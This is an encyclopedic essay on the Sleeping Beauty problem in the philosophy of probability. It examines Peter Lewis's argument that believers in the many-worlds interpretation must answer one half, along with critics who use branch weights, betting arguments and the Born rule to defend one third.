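# Quantum Sleeping Beauty: must believers in many worlds answer one half?

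## The Sleeping Beauty problem and probability in many worlds

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle in the philosophy of probability about what a person should believe when she does not know what day it is. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each on its own branch of reality. Both involve people who may know a great deal about the world but not where they are in it. In 2007 the philosopher Peter J. Lewis argued that anyone who accepts many worlds must give the less popular answer to the puzzle.

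### The puzzle

On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. All the wakings feel exactly alike, and Beauty knows the rules in advance. When she wakes, what credence (degree of belief, as a probability from 0 to 1) should she give to heads?

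Adam Elga put the puzzle in this form in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000) and answered 1/3. He credited Robert Stalnaker with the name; Stalnaker had learned of such cases from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. David Lewis (not the Peter Lewis mentioned above) replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2. The two camps, called thirders and halfers, distribute Beauty's credence over the three possible wakings as follows.

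| Possible waking | David Lewis (halfer) | Elga (thirder) |
|---|---|---|
| H1: heads, Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| T1: tails, Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| T2: tails, Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Beauty doesn't know how the coin landed, which is a fact about the world, or whether today is Monday or Tuesday, which concerns her own position in it. If the coin landed tails, even a complete history of the week would not tell her which day it is, because that history contains both wakings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) compares this second kind of ignorance to having a map without knowing where to put the "you are here" arrow. David Lewis had earlier given a purer example, in which two gods know every fact about their world but neither knows which god he is. They know that one throws down manna from the tallest mountain and the other throws thunderbolts from the coldest.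 A belief about where, when or who one is is called a self-locating belief. Its content is a centred proposition, which is true or false only relative to a particular person and time.

### Elga's argument for one third

Elga first supposes that someone tells Beauty, just after she wakes, that the coin landed tails. She then knows that she is in T1 or T2. The two feel the same, and the same facts about the world hold in both, so she should give them equal credence. Her credence after learning something should match the conditional credence she already had, so P(T1 | T1 or T2) = P(T2 | T1 or T2), and therefore P(T1) = P(T2).

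This step relies on a restricted indifference principle, which gives equal credence to indistinguishable situations within the same possible world. Elga later defended it in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), using the case of a villain who learns that a duplicate of him now exists. On Elga's view, the villain should give equal credence to being the duplicate and being the original. In Sleeping Beauty, the principle covers T1 and T2 but not H1, which belongs to a different possible world, where the coin landed heads. Elga therefore cannot use it to give each of the three wakings a credence of one third without a separate reason to set H1 equal to T1.

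Elga argues from the timing of the toss. The researchers wake Beauty on Monday however the coin lands, so they could toss it on Monday night without changing what her credence should be when she wakes. If she is then told that it is Monday, she knows that she is in H1 or T1, and heads now means that a fair coin not yet tossed will land heads. He assumes that her credence in this should be 1/2.

The general rule that supports him is one that David Lewis himself had formulated, the Principal Principle. Eleanor March, in *Is the Deutsch-Wallace Theorem Redundant?*, states it in this way: if an agent knows that the chance of an event is p, and everything else she knows is admissible, her credence in the event should be p. Admissible evidence is, roughly, evidence that carries no information about whether the event happens. If "it is Monday" is admissible, Bayes' rule does the rest:

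P(H1 | Monday) = P(H1) / (P(H1) + P(T1)) = 1/2, so P(H1) = P(T1).

All three credences are now equal, and since they add up to 1, each is 1/3.

A quicker argument for the same answer uses frequencies. If the researchers ran the experiment a thousand times, about 500 wakings would follow heads and about 1,000 would follow tails, so about a third of all wakings would follow heads. This will do little to persuade a halfer, because about half of the tosses would still land heads, and the dispute is over whether Beauty should match her credence to the share of tosses or the share of wakings. Elga's step-by-step argument is harder to reject because it does not assume an answer to that question.

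### What each answer costs

Halfers argue that when Beauty wakes, she should keep the credence of 1/2 that she gave heads on Sunday, because she has learned nothing relevant to how the coin landed. She was already certain on Sunday that she would wake at least once.

Elga grants most of this. He agrees that Beauty gets no "new information", by which he means evidence that rules out some possible world. But he argues that her position in time has become relevant to the coin toss. On waking, her credence in heads is 1/2 on the supposition that it is Monday and 0 on the supposition that it is Tuesday. Her overall credence must be the average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each day is: 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3. On Sunday Beauty can foresee that her credence in heads will be 1/3 on Monday, though she will neither learn anything new nor suffer any lapse of reason in between. Elga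 accepts the odd consequence that she still should not adopt that credence on Sunday. This conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, on which a rational person defers to the opinion she expects to hold later.

The halfer's view also has an awkward consequence. With credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, Beauty's credence in heads once she learns that it is Monday is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. If the researchers toss the coin on Monday night, she is then twice as confident of heads as of tails for a fair coin that they have not yet tossed. David Lewis accepted this. He argued that "it is Monday" is inadmissible evidence, because it gives Beauty information about the future, namely that she is not in it yet, and so the Principal Principle does not apply. Most people find this hard to believe, because learning that it is Monday gives her no hint, at least in any ordinary sense, of how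 the coin will fall.

A halfer cannot easily keep a credence of 1/2 in heads both before and after learning that it is Monday. Beauty's overall credence in heads is a weighted average of her credence given Monday and her credence given Tuesday. If these are 1/2 and 0, the average is 1/2 only if she is certain that it is Monday, and she plainly should not be. Some philosophers, known as double halfers, keep both values by giving up the ordinary rule for updating on self-locating evidence. The choice is then between changing one's mind without new information, being strangely confident about a future toss, and adopting a new theory of how to learn what day it is.

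Papineau and Durà-Vilà wrote in *A thirder and an Everettian*, a reply to Peter Lewis, that the overwhelming majority of philosophers were thirders and that they knew of only one definite halfer in print, David Lewis. Their list of thirders includes Lev Vaidman and Simon Saunders, two prominent defenders of many worlds who wrote about the puzzle together in 2001.

Philosophers as a whole are less decided. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, by David Bourget and David Chalmers, reports that 28% of the 429 responses favored one third, 19% favored one half and 40% were agnostic or undecided. Among decision theorists at a narrower set of departments, 54% favored one third and 8% one half, though that group had only 13 members. One half is therefore a minority answer, but a respectable one. An argument that commits believers in many worlds to one half puts some pressure on them, but rather less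 than the literature of the 2000s would suggest.

### A measurement in many worlds

The physicist Hugh Everett proposed the idea behind many worlds in 1957, and people who accept this interpretation are called Everettians. Textbook quantum mechanics has two rules for how a physical state changes. The state evolves smoothly and predictably between measurements, following the Schrödinger equation, and "collapses" at random to a single outcome at a measurement. Everettians drop the second rule and apply the first to everything, including observers.

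An electron's spin, measured along a chosen direction, comes out either up or down. Before the measurement the electron can be in a superposition, a combination of the two. Lu (2022), in *Personal Identity and Uncertainty in the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, writes out the case of an observer, Alice, who measures an electron for which the two outcomes have equal standing. In slightly simplified notation the joint state beforehand is

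(1/√2)(|up⟩ + |down⟩) ⊗ |Alice ready⟩

and afterwards it is

(1/√2)|up⟩ ⊗ |Alice sees up⟩ + (1/√2)|down⟩ ⊗ |Alice sees down⟩.

Each bracket describes a physical state, and the sign ⊗ joins the electron's state to Alice's. Everettians take both terms in the second line to describe something real. Alice has seen up on one branch and down on the other, and each successor remembers being the Alice who set up the experiment.

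The number in front of each term is its amplitude. Squaring its magnitude gives the branch weight, here 1/2 for each branch, and the weights of all branches add to 1. Vaidman calls this quantity the measure of existence of a world. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002, last revised June 2026), he stresses that nobody can feel this measure. A person on a branch of tiny weight sees things just as brightly and feels just as real as anyone else.

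Under the Born rule, the probability of observing an outcome equals its branch weight. Counting two branches gives the same answer only if their weights are equal. If outcome A has weight 1/3 and outcome B has weight 2/3, both outcomes still occur, and counting them would give each a probability of 1/2. Laboratory statistics agree with 1/3 and 2/3, so an Everettian has to recover those numbers.

### Probability when every outcome occurs

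An Everettian may not be entitled to any probabilities here at all. In a deterministic theory, probability normally reflects ignorance. The exact state of the atmosphere today may already determine whether it will rain tomorrow, but nobody knows that state, so the chance of rain measures what share of the states compatible with our knowledge lead to rain. Lu points out that Alice lacks this kind of ignorance, because she can know the full state before the measurement and calculate the full state after it. She knows that one successor will see up and one will see down, so it is unclear what she could be 50% sure of.

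March separates this worry from a second one. Even if talk of probability makes sense in a branching universe, we still need to explain why the probabilities should follow the Born rule rather than another rule. Everettians have given three main kinds of answer, which differ most over the first worry.

Saunders and the philosopher David Wallace hold that Alice is uncertain before the measurement. They borrow David Lewis's theory of persons, on which a person is a whole life extended through time. A life that will include seeing up and a life that will include seeing down share their early part, and Alice does not know which is hers. This view is attractive because branching would then behave like chance in every respect. In *Chance in the Everett interpretation*, Saunders (2016) lists three roles of chance (we measure it with statistics, credence should follow it, and chancy events are uncertain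 before they occur) and argues that branching fills all three.

It is hard to say what Alice is uncertain about. Peter Lewis and Paul Tappenden objected that before the split her word "I" refers to both lives at once, so she cannot use it to wonder which one is hers. Lu goes further, arguing that there is no hidden fact to wonder about, only two ways of grouping the same stages into a life. Jenann Ismael once defended this sort of uncertainty but gave it up in *Replies to Peter Lewis “Uncertainty and Probability for Branching Selves”* (2005), conceding that "there is nothing, pre-measurement, to be uncertain about". She proposed reading the Born probabilities as degrees of surprise after the event. Saunders has since developed an account that counts microstates and does without separate, diverging worlds.

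Vaidman places the uncertainty after the measurement. His experimenter takes a sleeping pill, and colleagues carry him to room A or room B depending on the result. When he wakes, with his eyes still closed, there is a fact about which room he is in, but he does not know it. This is ordinary self-locating ignorance, and explaining it requires no puzzling theory of persons. Sean Carroll, in *Why Probability in Quantum Mechanics is Given by the Wave Function Squared*, builds on the same interval between the branching and when the observer learns the result.

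Ignorance alone does not determine the credences, so Vaidman adds a postulate that credence should be proportional to measure of existence. He supports it with a symmetry argument. In the case with weights 1/3 and 2/3, suppose the experimenter in the heavier world, where the outcome is B, makes an otherwise irrelevant measurement that splits that world into two of weight 1/3 each. There are now three worlds of equal weight, two of them with outcome B, so if worlds of equal weight should get equal credence, B gets 2/3. The argument still assumes that credence should track weight. Before the first measurement, the agent's descendants do not exist yet, but Papineau and Durà-Vilà, in a second reply to Peter Lewis, quote Vaidman's 1998 statement that the agent can assign probabilities "according to the ignorance probability of each of his descendants".

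David Papineau and Hilary Greaves deny that Alice needs to be ignorant of anything. She knows that she will have both successors, and the branch weights tell her how much to care about each when she makes a decision. In practice she acts like a gambler. If outcome A has weight 1/3, she should be willing to pay £10 now so that her successors on the A branch receive £30. Deutsch and Wallace have tried to prove from axioms of rational choice that she must bet this way, but critics have disputed the axioms. On the caring account, there is no missing fact to look for, but the number that looks like Alice's credence no longer measures any doubt.

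These disagreements do not affect the credences for the equal-weight measurement. Papineau and Durà-Vilà report that Everettians all give spin-up a credence of 1/2 before the split, and still do afterwards while the result stays hidden. At that later stage, each successor knows what the whole universe contains but not which branch she is on. Beauty is in a similar position if someone tells her that the coin landed tails, because she then knows everything that happens that week except which of the two wakings she is in.

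## Lewis's argument, and whether two days are like two branches

In *Quantum Sleeping Beauty* (2007), Peter Lewis compared Beauty with an observer in many worlds and could find no good reason why philosophers treat probability so differently in the two cases. He made the cases more alike by removing the coin from the puzzle. In simplified Sleeping Beauty, the researchers tell Beauty on Sunday that they will wake her for an hour on both Monday and Tuesday, and that on Monday night they will give her a drug that makes her forget the first waking. Nothing in her room shows what day it is. The observer in many worlds measures an electron's spin, with branches of equal weight for up and down, but is blindfolded and does not see the result.

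### The argument in seven steps

1. Both people's experience branches. The observer has two successors, each of whom remembers being her, and neither of whom shares the other's new memories. Beauty on Sunday stands in the same relation to Beauty on Monday and Beauty on Tuesday, because the drug cuts Tuesday off from Monday.
2. Both people then get lost among the branches. When Beauty wakes, she gives a credence of 1/2 to "today is Monday", on the basis of an indifference principle. The blindfolded observer gives 1/2 to "the result is up in this branch", on the basis of the Born rule.
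3. Before the branching, their credences differ. Everettians want the observer to give 1/2 to "I will see up", just as if only one result were going to occur. Beauty, on Sunday, gives 1 to "I will wake up on Monday" and 1 to "I will wake up on Tuesday".
4. Cases with the same structure should get the same treatment of probability, unless someone can show a relevant difference between them.
5. Suppose we treat the observer like Beauty. She is then certain beforehand that she will see up, and equally certain that she will see down. This contradicts the Born rule, so it is fatal to many worlds as an interpretation of quantum mechanics.
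6. Suppose instead that we treat Beauty like the observer. On Sunday she gives 1/2 to waking on Monday and 1/2 to waking on Tuesday, as if only one of the wakings were going to happen.
7. Now put the coin back. Tails leads to the simplified case, so an Everettian must treat tails as if a second fair coin decided between Monday and Tuesday. Beauty then expects to wake once however the first coin lands. Waking tells her nothing about that coin, and her credence in heads stays at 1/2.

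The two-coin model in the last step gives these probabilities:

| First coin | Second coin | Beauty wakes on | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | none | Monday | 1/2 |
| Tails | heads | Monday | 1/4 |
| Tails | tails | Tuesday | 1/4 |

These are the credences David Lewis gave to H1, T1 and T2. The model also makes sense of his awkward conclusion that Beauty's credence in heads should rise to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. If she is sure to wake on Monday after heads but only half likely to after tails, this news is ordinary evidence for heads.

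The two-coin model does not fit Elga's version, in which the coin is tossed on Monday night. In an actual two-coin experiment, the researchers would have to toss before Monday morning because they would need the results to decide whether to wake Beauty that day. According to Peter Lewis, the motive for answering 1/3 is that Beauty expects to wake twice as often after tails, and the two-coin model does remove that expectation. But Elga's argument from the postponed toss does not depend on that expectation, so an Everettian who accepts step 7 still has to explain what is wrong with the argument.

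Lewis concludes that anyone who accepts many worlds must be a halfer, and equivalently that a thirder must reject many worlds. He does not argue that one half is correct or that many worlds is false. Someone confident in one third can therefore use his argument against many worlds, and Zhang (2026) notes in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* that people have used the puzzle this way. Darren Bradley agrees with Lewis that Everettians must be halfers, but holds that halfers are right anyway. Critics who want to keep both many worlds and one third have to reject step 4 by finding a relevant difference.

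Lewis himself considers the objection that branches have amplitudes, while nothing about Monday or Tuesday corresponds to an amplitude. He replies that this difference has no bearing on whether an agent can assign probabilities before the branching happens. That reply is too quick if the amplitudes are the reason an Everettian may assign those probabilities, and his critics later built their case on this point.

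### Acting as if uncertain

Step 7 is easiest to defend on the view of Saunders and Wallace, who hold that the observer is uncertain before the measurement. If Beauty is uncertain in the same way, on Sunday she does not know whether, given tails, she will wake on Monday or Tuesday, and when she wakes she does not know whether, given tails, it is Monday or Tuesday. Only her point of view has changed, so she has no reason to revise the 1/2 she gave to heads.

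Other Everettians, including Vaidman, Papineau and Greaves, deny that there is any such uncertainty beforehand. Lewis extends his argument to them by arguing that any Everettian account of probability must support exactly the behavior that real uncertainty would. He concludes that Beauty must act as if she did not know which day tails would bring, which includes being willing to bet on heads at even odds when she wakes.

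He does not work through such a bet. The following example is an illustration that does not come from his paper. At every waking, someone offers Beauty a bet of 1 on heads at even odds, so she wins 1 if the coin landed heads and loses 1 if it landed tails. After heads she bets once. After tails she bets twice and loses both times. If the payoffs of the two days add up, her expected result is

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−2) = −1/2.

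If she averages the two days, as an Everettian averages over two branches of equal weight, tails costs her only 1, and the expected result is

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−1) = 0.

So the bet is fair only if losses should be averaged over days as they are over branches. Averaging over branches makes sense because each successor loses only 1 and neither bears the other's loss. But Beauty bears both of her losses, so on Wednesday she is 2 poorer. Papineau and Greaves's observer divides her concern between branches according to their weights, but Monday and Tuesday have no such weights. In an ordinary week, nobody counts a loss on Tuesday at half its value because they also lived through Monday. An Everettian can therefore act as if uncertain about measurements without acting as if uncertain about days.

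The example does not prove that Beauty's credence in heads is 1/3. A halfer could turn down the same bet, because she knows that she will make it twice if it loses but only once if it wins. Her betting odds would then differ from her credence. This is also a problem for Lewis, because he uses the bets Beauty should accept to support the answer 1/2 for accounts without real uncertainty.

### Does it matter that reality branches?

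Papineau and Durà-Vilà reject step 4. For an Everettian, they argue, a spin measurement leaves two branches of reality with one result on each, whereas simplified Sleeping Beauty involves a single branch on which both wakings take place. Everettians adopt credences below 1 only when the future branches, so they can consistently assign 1/2 to each measurement result and 1 to each waking. Once the coin has landed tails, no chancy event remains, so nothing corresponds to the second coin, and Everettians have as much reason as anyone else to be thirders.

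In *Reply to Papineau and Durà-Vilà*, Lewis (2008, published 2009) questions whether this difference is fundamental. The underlying physics of many worlds contains no branching. Branches emerge only at large scales, through decoherence, in which contact with the surroundings stops the parts of a superposition from interfering with one another. In his view, both cases therefore involve one world in which the agent is unsure of her location. He also argues that even if the metaphysics does differ, the difference cannot matter to her credences, because he designed the two cases to match in what she knows and does not know.

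Papineau and Durà-Vilà, in *Reply to Lewis*, grant that nothing branches in the basic physics. But decoherence still produces separate regions of reality, each of which behaves like a classical world and contains its own observer, and a drug that erases memories does not produce such regions. They mainly object to the idea that credences can be settled without metaphysics. On the conventional interpretation of quantum mechanics, everyone applies the Principal Principle to measurement results, and Everettians can do the same. They hold that objective probabilities arise where decoherence produces branches, and that these probabilities equal the branch weights. In the spin measurement, each weight is 1/2. In simplified Sleeping Beauty, no such branching separates Monday from Tuesday, so the objective probability of each waking is 1, and on Sunday Beauty's credence in each should also be 1.

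This is a good answer to Lewis's argument. Many critics of many worlds doubt that branch weights count as objective probabilities. If those critics are right, many worlds is in trouble whatever Beauty should believe. But if branch weights are objective probabilities, an Everettian has a reason for the observer's credence of 1/2 that does not apply to days of the week. Lewis can still insist that any argument that justifies probabilities before a measurement should work for Beauty too, and whether it does depends on the argument.

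Papineau and Durà-Vilà themselves point out an argument that might support Lewis's step 6. They read Vaidman as saying that the observer before the measurement should adopt the credences her successors have before they learn which branch they are on, because what she knows does not differ substantially from what they know. Beauty, when she wakes on Monday or Tuesday, does not know which day it is, much as the successors do not know their branch, and what she knows does not differ substantially from what she knew on Sunday. By parallel reasoning, Beauty on Sunday should give 1/2 to each waking, as step 6 requires.

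They are not sure that the reasoning carries over. If it does, they say, it counts against Vaidman's account but not against the other versions of many worlds, because Beauty cannot be right to doubt on Sunday that she will wake on Monday. Lewis did not take up the suggestion, and questioned whether Vaidman really means to derive uncertainty before a measurement from ignorance after it. Vaidman is a thirder, so he would not welcome this support for the halfers either. In *Quantum Theory and Determinism* (2014) he attributes Lewis's answer to an error that the measure of existence reveals.

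### "Someone wakes on Monday" and "it is now Monday"

Wilson (2014), in *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty*, agrees that Everettians can be thirders but thinks Papineau and Durà-Vilà defend this badly. He accuses them of conflating two propositions. In the simplified case, "someone wakes on Monday" has probability 1, but for someone who has just woken, "it is now Monday" has a lower probability. Likewise, after the measurement, it is certain that someone sees up, but a blindfolded observer is uncertain whether the result in their own branch is up. Wilson argues that the two cases look alike again once we separate these propositions, and that Papineau and Durà-Vilà have not explained why the difference between days and branches should matter.

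Wilson is right about the credences people should have after the branching, but nobody in the exchange disputes them. Papineau and Durà-Vilà also say that Beauty should give 1/2 to "today is Monday" when she wakes. They disagree with Lewis about what she should believe on Sunday, when "it is now Monday" is plainly false and the relevant belief is "I will wake up on Monday". Wilson considers credences before the measurement irrelevant because he is asking how a measurement result can support many worlds over a single-world theory. That is reasonable for his question, but it does not help him against a reply to Lewis, because steps 3 to 6 of Lewis's argument all depend on what the agent should expect beforehand.

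Part of the objection does apply on Sunday. Before the measurement it is certain that someone will see up, so the fact that reality is about to branch does not by itself explain why the observer should give "I will see up" a credence below 1. Papineau and Durà-Vilà offer little beyond the fact of branching in their first paper, but in their rejoinder they explain the credence by using the branch weights as objective probabilities.

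### One sleeper or two successors

Peterson (2011), in *Qeauty and the Books*, uses diachronic Dutch books to look for the difference. These are sets of bets, placed at different times, that each look acceptable to the agent when she makes them but together guarantee that she loses money. He argues that such bets support one third in the original puzzle and the Everettian's credences in the quantum case, so one can consistently hold both.

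A small example, with stakes chosen here for simplicity, shows how this could be. Suppose Beauty gives heads a credence of 1/2 on Sunday and at every waking, and accepts any even-odds bet that is fair by that credence. On Sunday she bets 3 on tails, and at each waking she bets 2 on heads.

| Result of the coin | Two wakings of one person | Two successors, one waking each |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 + 2 = −1 |
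| Tails | +3 − 2 − 2 = −1 | +3 − 2 = +1 for each successor |

The single sleeper loses 1 whatever happens. If tails instead produces two successors on separate branches, each inherits the win from Sunday and loses only one later bet, so the guaranteed loss disappears. The result again depends on whether both losses fall on the same person.

Halfers can object, as before, that Beauty need not accept bets whose number depends on the coin toss. Betting arguments for one third were already disputed. Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, report that Hitchcock proposed a Dutch book argument for 1/3 and that Bradley and Leitgeb argued that it fails. Draper and Pust find that criticism unconvincing but see other serious problems with Hitchcock's argument, so they construct a new Dutch book to avoid those problems.

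As Wilson reconstructs it, the proposal behind the bets is that Beauty's case is special because she wakes unsure whether she has woken before. An observer who is certain of many worlds has no corresponding doubt, because she is sure that another observer on another branch sees the other result. Personal identity, or some causal or counterfactual dependence, links Beauty's two wakings, but nothing of the kind links observers on different branches. According to Peterson, it follows that if tails led to two distinct successors who each woke once, one half would be the correct answer.

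Wilson objects that Peterson never says why doubt about an earlier waking should affect Beauty's credence in the coin toss. He also objects that personal identity over time is vague. We can imagine a long series of cases, each only slightly different from the last, running from one in which the Monday and Tuesday sleepers are definitely the same person to one in which they are definitely two people. Somewhere in the series the correct credence would have to jump from 1/3 to 1/2, even though the sleepers might have no idea where. Wilson adds that Wolfgang Schwarz, who defends a similar view, has to accept a version of the halfer's awkward result. On Schwarz's view, if one of two successors is about to toss a fair coin that decides whether the other will be destroyed before waking, the one tossing the coin should be 2/3 confident of heads.

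The objection from gradual cases is a bigger problem for claims about credences than for claims about bets. Suppose each successor bears her own loss and also a fraction f of the other's. The fair price for a ticket that pays 1 on heads is then 1/(2 + f), which falls continuously from 1/2, when the successors share nothing, to 1/3, when they share everything. Someone who accepts Peterson's link could accept this gradual change in what Beauty should pay, but it is much less clear why her credence in heads should change too.

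Beauty's case may lie somewhere inside the series. Lewis counts the Monday and Tuesday sleepers as branches because the drug breaks the chain of memory between them, though they have the same body and memories up to Sunday. If memory unites a life, her week contains two lives that share a Sunday, and she could wonder which one is hers, much as Saunders and Wallace's observer does. If having the same body is enough to unite a life, one life includes both wakings and she has nothing to wonder about. Lewis's argument therefore works better with some theories of personal identity than with others, even for Everettians who believe in genuine uncertainty before a measurement.

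### Two credences in place of one

Lewis later took a different view of the original puzzle in *Credence and self-location* (2010). Thirders have to abandon or modify the Reflection Principle and conditionalization, the ordinary rule for updating on evidence, while halfers have to give up the Principal Principle. Lewis proposes to keep all three by separating two things that Beauty might believe. Her credence in "the coin landed heads", a proposition about the world, should be 1/2, and her credence in "the coin landed heads and it is Monday", a centred proposition, should be 1/3. He blames the earlier disagreement on the shared assumption that a proposition about the world is a special kind of centred proposition.

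If he is right, the 2007 conflict becomes much milder, because an Everettian could accept 1/2 for one proposition and a thirder's 1/3 for the other. But it is hard to see how the two numbers can differ. If the coin landed heads, Beauty wakes only on Monday, so whenever she is awake the two propositions are either both true or both false, and she knows this. Wilson therefore objects that she should give them the same credence. If she does not, and someone offers her a bet on heads when she wakes, she has no obvious way to choose which credence to use to price it.

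## What branch weights say when the coin is quantum

Peter Lewis granted that branches have amplitudes and days do not, but thought this irrelevant to whether an agent can assign probabilities before the branching. Lev Vaidman had already used branch weights to reach the opposite answer in *Probability and the Many Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Theory* (2001), where he replaced the coin with a photon that hits a semi-transparent mirror. On the many-worlds view, the photon both bounces off and passes through, on two branches of weight 1/2 each. As before, heads means the result that leads to one waking, and tails the result that leads to two.

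### Three wakings of equal weight

Vaidman worked the argument out with Simon Saunders, starting from his own sleeping-pill experiment, where credence in each branch is proportional to its weight. Beauty has more to be unsure about than his experimenter, because on the tails branch she doesn't know which day it is either. She could be in H1, T1 or T2. Vaidman gives each of these a credence in proportion to the weight of the branch it lies on, since she has no other information that could tell them apart. H1 lies on the heads branch, and T1 and T2 both lie on the tails branch, so all three get a weight of 1/2. Credences have to add up to 1, so we divide each weight by the total:

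P(H1) = P(T1) = P(T2) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1/3.

The quantum coin also changes the meaning of "the coin landed heads". With an ordinary coin, this is a claim about the whole world, and halfers complain that Beauty changes her credence in it without learning anything about the world. With a quantum coin, both results occur, so the sentence means "the result on my branch was heads", which is a centred proposition. Vaidman suggests that even David Lewis might have accepted 1/3 in this case. Vaidman adds that a quantum coin is the best fair coin there is, so Beauty should give the same answer for an ordinary one. That last step is less secure, because all three wakings take place with a quantum coin, whereas with an ordinary coin in a single world either H1 happens or T1 and T2 do.

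Groisman, Hallakoun and Vaidman (2013), in *The measure of existence of a quantum world and the Sleeping Beauty Problem*, defended the same answer against Peter Lewis. According to Zhang, who disagrees with them, they write down a separate quantum state for each day:

Monday: (1/√2)|heads, awake⟩ + (1/√2)|tails, awake⟩

Tuesday: (1/√2)|heads, asleep⟩ + (1/√2)|tails, awake⟩

Each of the four terms has a weight of 1/2. When Beauty wakes, she can rule out "heads, asleep", which leaves three terms of equal weight and a credence of 1/3 in each.

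They also deny that Lewis may replace the two wakings after tails with a second coin that picks one of them. After tails, each waking has a measure of 1 without the second coin, because Beauty wakes on both days in the same world, but only 1/2 with it. If Beauty knows that the result was tails, the second coin doesn't change her credences, because the two days have equal measures either way and she gives 1/2 to each. It does change them when heads is also possible, because the measures of H1, T1 and T2 are then 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2 without the second coin, but 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 with it.

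### Weighing wakings instead of counting them

The argument for 1/3 needs more than a count of the three wakings, because counting would give heads 1/3 even if the heads branch had a weight of 0.9 or 0.001. Many worlds does seem to allow such counting. Elga's restricted indifference principle applies only within a single possible world, but with a quantum coin all three wakings happen in one universe. The principle would then cover H1 as well as T1 and T2, and Elga would not need his argument from the postponed toss.

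Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, use a two-stage measurement to show how such counting conflicts with the Born rule. Alice's device measures a particle for which up and down have equal weights. If the result is up, a second device measures another particle. Alice looks at neither result.

| Stage | Branches and weights | Credence in "down" by counting branches | Credence in "down" by the Born rule |
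|---|---|---|---|
| After one measurement | up 1/2, down 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After both | up-up 1/4, up-down 1/4, down 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

If Alice counts branches, she becomes less confident of "down" although nothing has happened to her, her particle or her device. Branch counting also conflicts with the statistics physicists observe. In realistic cases there may be no definite number of branches, because decoherence does not divide the wave function into a fixed number of pieces.

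Sebens and Carroll therefore replace indifference with their Epistemic Separability Principle. Under this principle, your credence about which of several observers with identical experiences you are should not depend on the state of the rest of the universe. In the quantum version, Alice's credences about a result should depend only on the joint state of herself and her detector.

They derive the Born rule from it. Suppose Alice measures a spin with equal weights for up and down. A spin display shows the result, and a card display shows a heart on the up branch and a diamond on the down branch. Now suppose someone had wired the card display the other way round. For the spin display, the wiring is part of the rest of the universe, so the probability of down is the same with either wiring. For the card display, the spin display is part of the rest of the universe, so the probability of a heart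 is also the same with either wiring. But a heart goes with up in the original wiring and with down in the reversed wiring, so up and down are equally probable. For unequal weights, they divide the branches into pieces of equal weight and argue in the same way.

An argument of this kind makes H1 and T1 equally likely for Beauty. To compare T1 with T2, Sebens and Carroll strengthen the principle so that moving an observer and her surroundings to another place or time makes no difference either. T1 and T2 are then equally likely too, so each waking has probability 1/3. These are the two equations Elga used, reached without his assumption about a coin that nobody has tossed yet.

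Their general rule for the probability of being observer i is

P(i) = w_i / (sum of all w_j),

where w_i is the weight of the branch that observer i is on. The weights need not total 1, because a branch can contain several such observers or none, and the observers may live at different times. With one observer on every branch, the rule reduces to the Born rule. With all the observers on a single branch, it gives them equal credence, as Elga wanted. Sebens and Carroll note that Groisman and colleagues had proposed essentially the same rule.

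Carroll explains it for a wider audience in *Quantum Sleeping Beauty and the Multiverse*, where Beauty wakes twice after heads. The table below restates his two cases with two awakenings after tails, as in this report, and adds a biased coin.

| Case | Weight of H1 | Weight of T1 | Weight of T2 | Total | Credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/3 |
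| Lewis's two coins | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Biased coin, heads 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | about 0.82 |

On this account, Lewis gave the right answer to a different experiment, one with two coins. Three views that are easy to confuse give different answers for the biased coin. Someone who counts wakings gives heads a probability of 1/3, a halfer gives it 0.9, and someone who weights them by branch gives it 0.82, because the extra waking after tails carries little weight.

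The derivation has critics. Sebens and Carroll's general principle exempts changes that create more observers with the same experiences, but they apply the quantum version to Alice even though the second measurement adds another copy of her. They call the principle well motivated but not beyond doubt. Dawid and Friederich argue in *Epistemic separability and Everettian branches* (2019) that the quantum version is not a special case of the general one, and that only the success of quantum mechanics, including the Born rule, could motivate it. Gao objects in *Global Branching and Everettian Probability* (2025) that when the whole universe branches at once, distant observers lose the local information about amplitudes that the Born rule needs. An Everettian who accepts the Born rule on other grounds can still use the formula for Beauty, but needs another reason to set H1 equal to T1.

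The formula can also fail to give an answer. Sebens and Carroll consider a branch on which the number of observers grows over time as e^(ωt) while the amplitude shrinks as e^(−γt). The weight shrinks as e^(−2γt), so the total is finite only if 2γ > ω. Otherwise the numerator and denominator are both infinite.

### Do the weights belong to worlds or to wakings?

Zhang argues that a squared amplitude gives the probability of a world, not of an event inside it. The quantum coin splits the world only once, into a heads world and a tails world of weight 1/2 each. Beauty wakes in one or the other, so the Born rule gives heads 1/2 directly, and the two wakings after tails share the other 1/2. Zhang accuses Groisman and colleagues of normalising the weights (scaling them to add up to 1) twice, first when they write down each day's state and again after they remove "heads, asleep".

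Scaling twice is fine in itself. Anyone who rules out a possibility has to scale up the ones that are left, and Zhang does this too, dividing 1/2 by 3/4 to get a credence of 2/3 in heads when Beauty learns that it is Monday. Zhang disagrees with Groisman and colleagues about what the possibilities were to begin with. They treat "heads, Tuesday, asleep" as a separate possibility that Beauty eliminates by waking, whereas Zhang treats the whole heads world as one possibility and holds that Beauty eliminates no part of it by being awake.

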